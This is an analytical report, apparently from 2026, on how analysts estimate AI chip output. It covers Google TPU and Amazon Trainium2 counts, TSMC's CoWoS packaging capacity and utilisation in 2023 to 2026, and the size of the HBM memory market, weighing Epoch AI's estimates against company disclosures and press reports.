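The evidence on Broadcom's margin comes mostly from Tan's remarks to investors. In early 2024 he said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75 percent. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly indicated that they earned less. The bank UBS estimated 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin had fallen to between 45 and 50 percent. Epoch AI settles on about 60 percent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65, though its middle prices for the four chips in the table correspond to about 57 percent.

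Small disagreements about the margin have a large effect on the count. In Epoch AI's dataset, the TPUs sold in 2024 were about 1.45 million v5e, 520,000 v5p and 210,000 v6e. At the midpoints of the cost ranges, a chip in that mix cost about $1,570 to make on average. If Google spent $7.25 billion, then

| Broadcom's margin | Average price | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,140 | 2.31 million |
| 55% | $3,490 | 2.08 million |
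| 60% | $3,925 | 1.85 million |
| 65% | $4,485 | 1.62 million |

The estimated number of chips is proportional to one minus the margin, so lowering the assumed margin from 65 percent to 50 percent raises the estimate by 43 percent (0.50 ÷ 0.35 = 1.43). Raising the figure for Google's spending from $7 billion to $7.5 billion increases the estimate by only 7 percent. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the margin.

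Epoch AI's own total for calendar 2024 is 2.19 million TPUs, which cost $7.9 billion at the middle prices. Part of the difference arises because Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year, so calendar 2024 includes two later months, when Google was buying more.

The split between models is another weak point, since $7.25 billion would buy 2.7 million v5e chips or 1.2 million v5p chips. Google says little about the split, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, conversations with experts and the dates of Google's product announcements. The dates are more useful than they would be for Nvidia, because TPU production tends to switch quickly from one model to its successor and Google usually announces a chip around the time production starts. However, the v5e was in production months before its preview in August 2023.

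An error in the split between v5e and v5p chips makes little difference to the estimate of total computing power, because $7.25 billion would buy about 530,000 H100-equivalents if spent entirely on v5e and about 560,000 if spent entirely on v5p. The v6e offers about three times as much computing power per dollar as either, so getting the date of the switch from v5e to v6e wrong by a quarter would distort the total badly. Epoch AI counts 2.35 million TPUs from January to early November 2025, only slightly more than in all of 2024, but their combined computing power was about three times as great.

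Outside price estimates mostly support the model. One research firm's figures for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to Epoch AI's, but the firm puts the v7 at $8,000. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. If Epoch's production costs are right, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31 to 43 percent, less than the figure Tan rejected, so the higher prices seem more likely. The difference matters more from 2026, when Google planned to make the v7 in large numbers. $10 billion would buy about 830,000 chips at $12,000 each, or 1.25 million at $8,000.

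### The Trainium2 overestimate

Amazon has no supplier whose accounts are as useful as Broadcom's. Marvell and Alchip, its outside design partners, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. For Trainium2, which Amazon launched in late 2024, Epoch AI based its estimate on data centres instead.

It was tracking two large Amazon sites, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. Both belong to Project Rainier, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, its largest customer for computing power. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the Indiana site had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi site about 320,000. To get from these sites to all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it needed two more numbers:

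total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips).

It estimated that the sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's chips, because SemiAnalysis had put Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the sites opened, at about 15 percent of its year-end level. It roughly guessed Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60 to 90 percent, based partly on Amazon's Trainium2 revenue. That revenue grew by 150 percent in the third quarter of 2025, just after the sites came into use, so 60 percent of the quarter's revenue was new.

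With the midpoints of both ranges, the formula gives 1.03 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

That calculation appears in documentation that Epoch AI revised after Amazon had disclosed the real figure. Epoch AI had earlier used the same kind of evidence to estimate a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 28 January 2026, its dataset showed 500,000 for 2024 and 2 million for 2025, with a note that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. Eight days later, Amazon (2026) said in its fourth-quarter results that 1.4 million had "landed", which made the estimate about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number and recorded the mistake in its documentation.

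The revised range includes 1.4 million, but it was drawn up after that figure was known, so it is weak evidence that the method works. The January entries gave no range, and even their minimum of 2 million was too high.

Errors in either the shares or the site counts could have produced the gap. To get 1.4 million from the site counts, the product of the two shares must be 74 percent, which requires values near the top of their ranges, for example 85 percent and 87 percent. To get 2.5 million, the product must be about 41 percent, just below the product of the lowest values in the two ranges. The January figure therefore needed either very low shares or more chips at the two sites than Epoch AI later assumed.

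The site counts look at least as doubtful. In February Amazon still described Project Rainier as having "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, and it often uses that name for the Indiana site alone. If Indiana had 500,000 chips instead of 714,000, the two sites together had 820,000, and the midpoint shares give a total of 1.41 million. This is a close match, though it could be a coincidence. Amazon had nearly reached 500,000 in October and planned to have 1 million by the end of the year, so "500,000+" may have been out of date.

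A comparison for the middle of 2025 also suggests that the site counts were too high. Epoch AI estimated that the two sites had 750,000 chips by then. Its revised timeline has Amazon receiving the same total, with about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. If both estimates were right, every Trainium2 would have been at those two sites, with none left for Amazon's own services or for the capacity Anthropic already had elsewhere. Deliveries may have come earlier than the timeline assumes. But satellite images show only buildings and outdoor equipment, and a building that looks finished may be half empty.

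Supply-side evidence suggested a lower number. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of just under 1.4 million over the two years. The forecast was nearly a year old by January 2026, which was some reason to distrust it, but it deserved more weight than it got.

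No one could have found the mistake from Amazon's own accounts. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a Trainium2 at about $4,000, so the 1.1 million chips that didn't exist would have cost $4.4 billion, or 2 percent of the $215 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025. The error was much more visible in computing power, at roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates for Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, are proportionally less certain, ranging from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. But each chip has only about 30 percent of a Trainium2's computing power, so Epoch AI calculates that even 1 million would provide about a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon's own AI chips.

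### What "landed" could mean

Amazon's figure is a minimum, since Jassy said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. It is also ambiguous, because "landed" might mean that the chips had arrived at Amazon or that they were running. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* changed the word to "deployed", which assumes that they were running and hides the ambiguity from an analyst who reads only that article.

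The date of the figure is also unclear. It appeared among the highlights, outside the quarterly accounts, so it probably described the position on 5 February rather than 31 December. Epoch AI's revised timeline has Amazon receiving about 25,000 chips a week in late 2025. At that rate, about 130,000 would have arrived between the two dates, making the year-end figure about 9 percent lower. Any chips that had arrived but weren't yet running would raise the year-end figure. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10 percent.

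Even so, the estimate of 2.5 million still looks too high. If both numbers were right, Amazon would have had 1.1 million chips that had not "landed", nearly two quarters of deliveries even at January's higher rate. Amazon would have had little reason to leave that many idle, because customers had reserved all its Trainium2 capacity.

### Disclosures later in 2026

In April Amazon reported that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, and that more than half were Trainium. These figures are a second test of the January estimate, which had 1.58 million Trainium2 chips arriving in the last three quarters of 2025. Another quarter at the fourth quarter's pace would have brought the total to 2.15 million, which would account for all the chips Amazon reported and leave none from Nvidia. The revised timeline has about 880,000 arriving in those three quarters, so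 Amazon needed only about 170,000 more Trainium chips of any generation in early 2026 for Trainium to exceed half the total.

The April figure combines Trainium2 with Trainium3, which began shipping around the start of the year. An analyst also can't add it to February's 1.4 million, because the periods they cover overlap by about ten months.

Later statements are harder to use. Amazon (2026) gave no Trainium count among the highlights of its July results. In October Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, according to the Associated Press report *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy didn't say how many were Trainium. If April's majority still held, Amazon was installing at least 1.1 million Trainium chips a year.

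That pace is only about 7 percent above April's 12-month total, although Amazon expected its capital spending to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Newer chips are more expensive and more powerful, and much of the money goes on buildings and other equipment, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how fast Amazon's computing power was growing.

Amazon's revenue figures for its chip business are less helpful because none of them separates Trainium from the other chips. In February Amazon put the annual rate at over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In April it put the rate at over $20 billion, but this time it included Nitro, a networking and security chip, so some of the apparent doubling may come from the change in definition. Amazon gave a rate of over $25 billion in July, and 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) still used that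 figure in December.

Both companies are starting to seek buyers outside their own data centres. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its cloud in late 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Google is further along. Google and Broadcom decided to sell TPUs directly to companies such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI expected deliveries to begin in 2026. By October Alphabet was reporting demand from nearly 100 TPU customers and expected TPU revenue to grow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). Those customers may rent or buy TPUs, so we can't tell from the customer count how many chips Google has sold.

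Outside sales will eventually give analysts some revenue to work with, but they also mean that the calculation that worked for 2024 no longer does. If Broadcom ships TPUs directly to Anthropic, subtracting every customer except Google from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue will leave those TPUs out. If Google buys the chips and resells them, both companies will record revenue from the same chips, and adding the two together will count them twice.

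## Packaging at TSMC, 2023 to 2025

In mid-2023 TSMC told investors that it could not package as many AI chips as its customers wanted. That September its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the scarcity of AI chips on "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity" and expected the shortage to last another year and a half, according to Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*. TSMC had an interest in stressing demand, and it has never published the capacity figure needed to check its account.

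Outsiders have tested the claim by estimating how much packaging TSMC could do and how much its AI customers used. Packaging was probably what limited output if those customers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity, but not if TSMC had plenty to spare.

### Capacity from the trade press

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in packaging wafers per month. These are separate from the wafers that carry processors, and each holds roughly 12 to 29 interposers, depending on the chip.

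Epoch AI starts from these year-end figures:

| End of year | Wafers per month | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 |

All three figures appear in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a forum post by Nenni that reproduces a newsletter called SEMI Vision. The post dates from the end of 2024, so its figure for 2025 was a forecast. Other forecasts were similar. In October 2024 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES expected more than 65,000 by the end of 2025. In March 2025 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo (2025) reported in *I conducted an industry survey on TSMC and Nvidia* that TSMC was aiming for about 70,000. None of these figures for 2025 was counted afterwards, and they may share sources.

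On Epoch AI's straight line between the midpoints, capacity rises by 32,500 wafers a month over 2025, or about 2,700 each month. The average for the year is 53,750, so

annual capacity = 53,750 × 12 = 645,000 wafers.

The low ends of the ranges give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. The same method gives 312,000 for 2024. Real capacity grows in steps as buildings open and machines arrive, so the line is least reliable for single quarters. At the start of 2025 the line rises by 7 percent a month, so a two-month delay in opening a new building would cause a large error in the quarter's figure.

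TSMC's remarks provide a loose check. The company said that capacity more than doubled in 2024 and that it planned to double it again in 2025, which matches the rise from 312,000 to 645,000. It also said that advanced packaging brought in over 8 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to TechSoda's *TSMC 4Q24 earnings conference highlights*. That is about $7.2 billion, which would pay for 600,000 wafers at Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per wafer, far more than any estimate of CoWoS capacity that year. Advanced packaging presumably includes other kinds besides CoWoS, so the revenue figure gives only a high upper limit.

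### From chips to packaging wafers

On the demand side, the formula for each chip is

wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield).

Take the 791,000 H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024. If a wafer holds 29 of them and 97 percent of packages work, Nvidia needed

791,000 ÷ (29 × 0.97) ≈ 28,100 wafers.

To allow for the eight-week delay, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of these wafers (18,700) to the second quarter and the rest (9,400) to the third. It then does the same for every chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, adds up the wafers in each quarter and divides each total by capacity.

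Yield makes little difference for a mature process. Moving it from 95 to 99 percent changes the estimate by 4 percent, and *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts it near the top of that range. The number of packages per wafer matters far more, and published figures differ by a factor of three. The Greenpeace appendix assumes only 9 H100s per wafer. At that rate, the same 791,000 chips would need about 89,000 wafers, slightly more than TSMC's interpolated capacity for the third quarter.

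The wafer's area is also evidence against the lower figure. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so 9 packages per wafer would leave about 7,850 square millimetres for each. The H100's processor and its five memory stacks cover about 1,400. At 29 packages per wafer, each has about 2,440, which leaves a plausible amount of space for wiring, gaps and waste at the wafer's edge.

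### Chips that Nvidia had not sold

A count based on sales leaves out chips that were finished but unsold, or still half-finished, when the period ended. Epoch AI estimates their number from the inventory in Nvidia's January 2026 accounts.

Epoch AI converts the $8.8 billion of finished goods into an estimate of packaging wafers used. It first subtracts about $2.4 billion for 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock, because it thinks TSMC packaged most of them earlier in the year. That leaves $6.4 billion. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and the extra memory in a B300 adds roughly $1,400. If three-quarters of the remaining stock were B300s, as Epoch AI assumes, the average cost was about $7,500 per chip and the stock was about 850,000 chips. At 14 chips per wafer, a Morgan Stanley estimate for Blackwell, they used about 61,000 wafers, nearly a tenth of TSMC's 2025 packaging capacity.

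This step is less certain than the sales figures. Epoch AI treats all of the finished goods as AI chips, although it assumes that GPUs make up only 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory overall. Applying 75 percent here would reduce the 850,000 to about 560,000.

Some of the work in process consists of processor dies that haven't reached the packaging line. A die waits one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests. Epoch AI therefore assumes that 70 percent of the unfinished chips had already used packaging capacity, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. Some of these chips entered packaging in January 2026, before Nvidia's year-end, so they don't belong in the 2025 total.

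Epoch AI uses different methods for the other three companies. AMD had already reported its early 2026 sales, so Epoch AI uses those plus an allowance for finished but unsold chips. Google's and Amazon's manufacturers hold the unfinished chips, so Epoch AI projects how many chips the two companies would receive in early 2026. For Amazon, it extends 2025's growth of about 17 percent a quarter and projects 390,000 Trainium2 chips. For Google, it uses Broadcom's revenue forecast to project 441,000 TPUs, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.

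### How full the packaging lines were

Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024. The table shows its estimates of their shares for 2025. Multiplying these shares by the interpolated capacity gives the number of wafers used.

| Quarter | Capacity (wafers) | Share used | Wafers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 |
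| Q2 2025 | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 |

The wafers add up to about 562,000, or 87 percent of the year's capacity. The share of capacity used fell in the second quarter because TSMC added capacity while the number of wafers used hardly changed. The drop came almost exactly a year and a half after Liu's forecast.

The winter figures of 98 and 99 percent suggest that packaging was the bottleneck, but they are that high because they include unsold chips. US export controls left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not sell, and by Epoch AI's timing, TSMC packaged roughly half of them in each of those two quarters. At 29 per wafer, they used about 11,000 or 12,000 wafers a quarter. Without them, the shares would have been around 89 percent. They belong in the figures because TSMC did package them,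 but an analyst who looked only at sales would have seen much more spare capacity.

Capacity in late 2024 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers that year, or 53.4 percent of the total. That implies a total of about 350,000, while the midpoints give 312,000. If capacity in the fourth quarter was lower by the same proportion, the four companies would have used 110 percent of it, which is impossible. Either TSMC had more capacity than the midpoints suggest or the estimate of demand is too high, and an error of 10 percent in either direction is enough to change whether the packaging lines appear full.

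The four companies appear not to have needed all of the CoWoS capacity in 2025. In Epoch AI's simulation, the chance that their demand exceeded supply was close to zero for the year as a whole, though not for the first quarter. Other customers may have used the remaining 13 percent. According to a forecast in the newsletter that Nenni posted, Intel, Xilinx and unnamed customers would need 6 percent of capacity in 2025, and the chip designer Marvell another 8 percent, though some of Marvell's share was for Amazon, which Epoch AI already counts. Untracked customers could therefore account for anything from about half of the remainder to all of it.

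Epoch AI's undercount of Blackwell chips may also explain some of the remainder. The roughly 460,000 missing chips would have needed about 33,000 wafers, and if TSMC packaged them all in 2025, the annual share rises from 87 to 92 percent.

The error could also run in the opposite direction, because TSMC wasn't the only company doing this work. DIGITIMES expected the packaging firms Amkor and ASE to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides the four companies' total demand by TSMC's capacity, so any chips packaged elsewhere make TSMC look busier than it was.

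The average also combines two processes that were not equally busy. CoWoS-S, which TSMC used for Hopper and most other AI chips, has one large silicon interposer. CoWoS-L, which it used for Blackwell, instead has small silicon bridges set in a layer of wiring. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while supply of CoWoS-L stayed tight. Packaging could therefore still have limited Blackwell production, even with the overall share at 84 percent. By then memory was becoming scarce as well, and the four companies' share of the HBM supply was rising while their share of packaging fell.

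Other estimates of the number of wafers are close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 in 2025. In March of that year, Kuo reported orders of about 370,000, based on a supply-chain survey. Epoch AI's figure comes mainly from later sales and inventory, so the agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two forecasts. JP Morgan's figures for AMD are also close to Epoch AI's. Its 2025 figure for Broadcom, 96,000 wafers, is well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, but Broadcom has other customers, including Meta.

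### Two annual figures from Epoch AI

Epoch AI has published another version of this analysis, in which the four companies used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 instead of 87 percent. The difference comes mostly from how each version handles the eight-week delay.

The 87 percent estimate dates demand by when TSMC packaged each chip and compares the total with capacity in the same calendar quarter. The other estimate shifts the supply period instead, comparing the chips of 2025 with capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025. Capacity was growing quickly, so it was lower over this earlier period, at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers instead of 645,000. Dividing the same 562,000 wafers by the middle of that range gives 93 percent.

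The two versions also count inventory differently. The one that gives over 90 percent adds the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories over the year and assumes that 50 percent rather than 70 percent of unfinished chips had reached packaging. It does not account for chips held by Google's and Amazon's suppliers.

The 87 percent figure is more convincing. Many of the chips in Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 had entered packaging in December or January. The version that moves supply counts these chips as demand but leaves out the capacity TSMC used to package them, which raises the share.

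### De Vries-Gao's estimate from capacity

A researcher who accepts that packaging was the bottleneck can use the same formula to estimate chip output from packaging capacity. Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) did this in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, to estimate how much electricity AI hardware uses. He started from analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023, with Nvidia taking 44 percent, and 327,400 in 2024, with Nvidia taking 48 percent.

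For 2024 that gave Nvidia about 158,000 wafers. He set aside 43,000 for Blackwell and the other 115,000 for Hopper. At 29 chips per wafer and a perfect yield, those 115,000 wafers would make 3.34 million Hopper chips.

| Chip | Year | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 2023 | 27,600 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2023 | 27,600 | 29 | 802,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2024 | 115,100 | 29 | 3.34 million |
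| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI200 series | 2023 | 10,400 | 16 | 167,000 |
| AMD MI300 series | 2024 | 32,800 | 12 | 393,000 |

The equal split between Ampere and Hopper in 2023 and the figure of 7 for Blackwell are both assumptions. The Blackwell figure is half of Morgan Stanley's estimate, to allow for the trouble TSMC and Nvidia had with early production. The result is plausible, because Nvidia's $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 equals sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips at Epoch AI's prices. But more chips were already being packaged for the next quarter, so 7 may be a little low.

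De Vries-Gao's Hopper figure is more sensitive to Nvidia's share of capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2024 would leave 144,000 for Hopper and raise the count to almost 4.2 million. JP Morgan's estimate was higher, at 192,000 wafers. De Vries-Gao did not convert 43 percent of capacity into chip counts, because the companies using it, including Google, had not published the dimensions of their chips. Epoch AI instead estimates the size of each interposer from the processor dies and memory stacks that have to fit on it.

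De Vries-Gao also wrote the Greenpeace appendix, which gives a similar number of Hopper chips for 2024, about 3.06 million, from different inputs. It assumes that TSMC ran at 40,000 wafers a month all year, a level it reached only at the end, and so assigns 344,000 wafers to Hopper, three times as many as the *Joule* article. It also assumes 9 chips per wafer, about a third of the *Joule* figure, so the two errors nearly cancel. An analyst who compared only the totals would take the close match as support for both estimates.

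His method also can't show that packaging was the bottleneck, since it assumes that customers used every wafer. For evidence of a bottleneck, he relied on TSMC's earnings calls. In late 2024 the company told investors that demand for CoWoS far exceeded what it could supply.

### The reported order cuts of January 2025

On 15 January 2025, the day before TSMC's results, the Taiwanese press reported that TSMC's largest customers were cutting CoWoS orders. TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) summarised the stories. *Economic Daily News* wrote that Nvidia might cut its CoWoS-S orders at TSMC and a smaller Taiwanese manufacturer, UMC, by as much as 80 percent, which would cost TSMC 1 to 2 percent of its revenue. *Commercial Times* wrote that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity they had booked, but that Nvidia was moving its orders to CoWoS-L and total demand hadn't changed.

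A net cut on that scale would have been large. One to two percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue is $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, enough to pay for 75,000 to 150,000 CoWoS-S wafers at $12,000 each. Kuo put Nvidia's orders for all of 2025 at about 370,000 wafers.

The next day, an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, about the reports. "That's a rumor. I assure you," Wei replied, according to the transcript Nenni (2025) posted in *TSMC Reports Fourth Quarter EPS of NT$14.45 (+38.8%)*. He added that customers would not cut orders and that TSMC was still increasing capacity. Asked whether HBM might be a tighter constraint than CoWoS, he said only that his own capacity was very tight, adding, "I don't want to say I'm the bottleneck." Jensen Huang, in Taiwan the same day, said Nvidia's orders were growing, according to The Bamboo Works' *TSMC profits from AI development no matter which way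 political winds blow*.

Both men had an obvious reason to deny the reports, but there was also a technical explanation. According to TechPowerUp, Kuo had reported that Nvidia was replacing several single-die Blackwell products, which would have used CoWoS-S, with two-die versions that needed CoWoS-L. Nvidia was also winding down Hopper, which also used CoWoS-S. A supplier that worked only on CoWoS-S would have seen its orders fall steeply and could have reported this honestly.

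*Economic Daily News* itself soon reported the reverse. According to Nomad76's summary of the later report, *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA*, Nvidia had secured over 70 percent of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025, and its shipments would grow by more than 20 percent a quarter.

The rumour returned in March, when *Commercial Times* reported that packaging orders might decline as Hopper production ended, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Orders Reportedly Face Decline Concerns as Hopper Ends* (2025). This time the rumour was that Nvidia had cut its 2025 allocation from over 400,000 wafers to 380,000. Kuo found that orders had barely changed since late 2024. He suggested that some investors had started from an inflated figure and others had mistaken a faster switch from the B200 to the B300 for a reduction.

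Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia's use of CoWoS roughly doubled, from 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, which supports Wei and Kuo on the total. The January reports were probably right that CoWoS-S orders were falling. But anyone who subtracted those cuts from Nvidia's total without adding the new CoWoS-L orders would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### The reported booking for 2026

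A leaked order can also exceed the available capacity. In *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, Zuhair cites a late-2025 DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. The information came from packaging-equipment suppliers, which benefit when people expect expansion.

The newsletter that Nenni posted predicted 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Interpolating from 70,000 to the midpoint of 100,000 gives

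(70,000 + 100,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1.02 million wafers for the year.

Nvidia's booking would be 78 to 83 percent of that, compared with 58.5 percent in 2025. It would leave at most 220,000 wafers for everyone else, fewer than they had in 2025, even though Google and Amazon were both expanding. Nvidia's share would also be hard to reconcile with the original headline, DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, since few people would describe four-fifths as "over half".

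Two things could reconcile the figures. The booking may include packaging at other companies. The DIGITIMES article also covers ASE, Amkor and UMC, and an earlier DIGITIMES forecast put the whole industry's capacity for CoWoS and similar processes at 1.313 million wafers in 2026. Nvidia's booking would be 61 to 65 percent of that. TSMC may also have expanded faster than expected. By September 2026 the estimate of its monthly capacity at the end of the year had risen to 130,000 wafers, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report. That raises the year's total to 1.2 million.

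Banks' forecasts for Nvidia were lower. Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 wafers, 510,000 of them at TSMC, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). UBS forecast 678,000, as Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*.

| Estimate of Nvidia's wafers for 2026 | Share of 1.02 million | Share of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
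| Morgan Stanley, TSMC only: 510,000 | 50% | 43% |
| UBS: 678,000 | 66% | 57% |
| DIGITIMES: 800,000–850,000 | 78–83% | 67–71% |

Nvidia's revenue now provides a rough check on the figure of 800,000 wafers a year. At $35,000 to $40,000 per chip and 14 chips per wafer, compute revenue of $86 billion to $96 billion in the quarter to October 2026 corresponds to 154,000 to 196,000 wafers, or 610,000 to 780,000 a year at the same rate. Sales were lower earlier in the year, so 800,000 looks too high. But this calculation treats every chip as a Blackwell, and DIGITIMES expected the newer Rubin chips to use more packaging. If only 12 fit on a wafer, the top of the range rises to about 910,000.

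It is also possible that the booking was accurate when the equipment suppliers heard of it but never led to that many finished packages. During a shortage, Nvidia has good reason to reserve more capacity than it expects to use. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging was still short in September 2026. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) had reported that new packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive. A customer that reserved too little could not have made up the difference within the year.

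## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had spare packaging capacity from the second quarter of 2025, but the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into each package was getting scarcer. The dies in an HBM stack are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones, computers and servers, so HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron seldom report HBM revenue separately, so outsiders have to estimate the size of the HBM market.

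### Estimating the HBM market

Epoch AI scales up from a single maker:

total HBM market = maker's HBM revenue ÷ maker's share of the market.

Micron is the simplest case. On 23 September 2025, in Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put HBM revenue for the quarter to late August at "nearly $2 billion". The market-research firm Counterpoint Research had given Micron 21 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025, with 62 percent for SK Hynix and 17 percent for Samsung. So

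$2.0 billion ÷ 0.21 ≈ $9.5 billion,

which is also Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter.

For SK Hynix, an analyst has to estimate the HBM revenue as well. Counterpoint Research (2025) put the company's third-quarter DRAM revenue at $13.7 billion, with 40 percent, or about $5.5 billion, from HBM. Dividing that by SK Hynix's second-quarter HBM share of 62 percent gives a market of $8.8 billion. But that share was probably out of date, because Counterpoint put Samsung at 22 percent in the third quarter, ahead of Micron, according to Wccftech. If Micron still had 21 percent, SK Hynix had 57 percent and the market was $9.6 billion. The two methods then give similar results, though both rely on Counterpoint for the shares.

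| Maker | HBM revenue | Assumed share | Implied market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | $2.0 billion | 20% | $10.0 billion |
| Micron | $2.0 billion | 21% | $9.5 billion |
| Micron | $2.0 billion | 22.4% | $8.9 billion |
| Micron | $2.0 billion | 25.8% | $7.8 billion |
| SK Hynix | $5.5 billion | 57% | $9.6 billion |
| SK Hynix | $5.5 billion | 62% | $8.8 billion |

An error of one percentage point in Micron's share changes the estimate by about 5 percent. The same error in SK Hynix's share changes it by less than 2 percent, which is a reason to start from SK Hynix, but SK Hynix's HBM revenue is less certain than Micron's. If HBM was 38 or 42 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue instead of 40, the estimate also changes by 5 percent.

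The higher shares for Micron in the table are based on a remark by Mehrotra, who expected Micron's share of HBM to match its share of all DRAM in the third quarter. Omdia put that DRAM share at 25.8 percent, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix maintains lead in global DRAM market in Q3* (2025), while ChinaFlashMarket put it at 22.4 percent, according to SemiMedia's *AI-driven demand propels Samsung's DRAM recovery* (2025).

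ChinaFlashMarket and TrendForce seem to disagree partly because their figures for Micron's DRAM revenue cover different months. ChinaFlashMarket's figure, $8.98 billion, is almost exactly what Micron reported for June to August. TrendForce's figure, $10.65 billion according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), is close to the $10.8 billion Micron later reported for September to November. Two-thirds of Micron's revenue from the first period plus one-third from the second would give about $9.6 billion for the calendar quarter, July to September, which is between the two firms' figures.

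The units also differ, because Counterpoint Research (2025) describes Samsung's 17 percent as a share of HBM shipments and the formula needs a share of revenue. Micron's HBM revenue was growing mainly because of HBM3E, the newest and most expensive generation then on sale, so Micron's share of revenue was probably higher than its share of shipments. That would make $9.5 billion slightly too high.

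These errors affect any estimate of how much of the market AI chips used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 92 percent of HBM by value in the third quarter of 2025, or about $8.7 billion. Their share would be 87 percent if the market was $10 billion and 98 percent if it was $8.9 billion. If the market was $7.8 billion, their share would be 113 percent, which is impossible, so either Micron's share of HBM was well below 25.8 percent or Epoch AI has overestimated what the four companies used.

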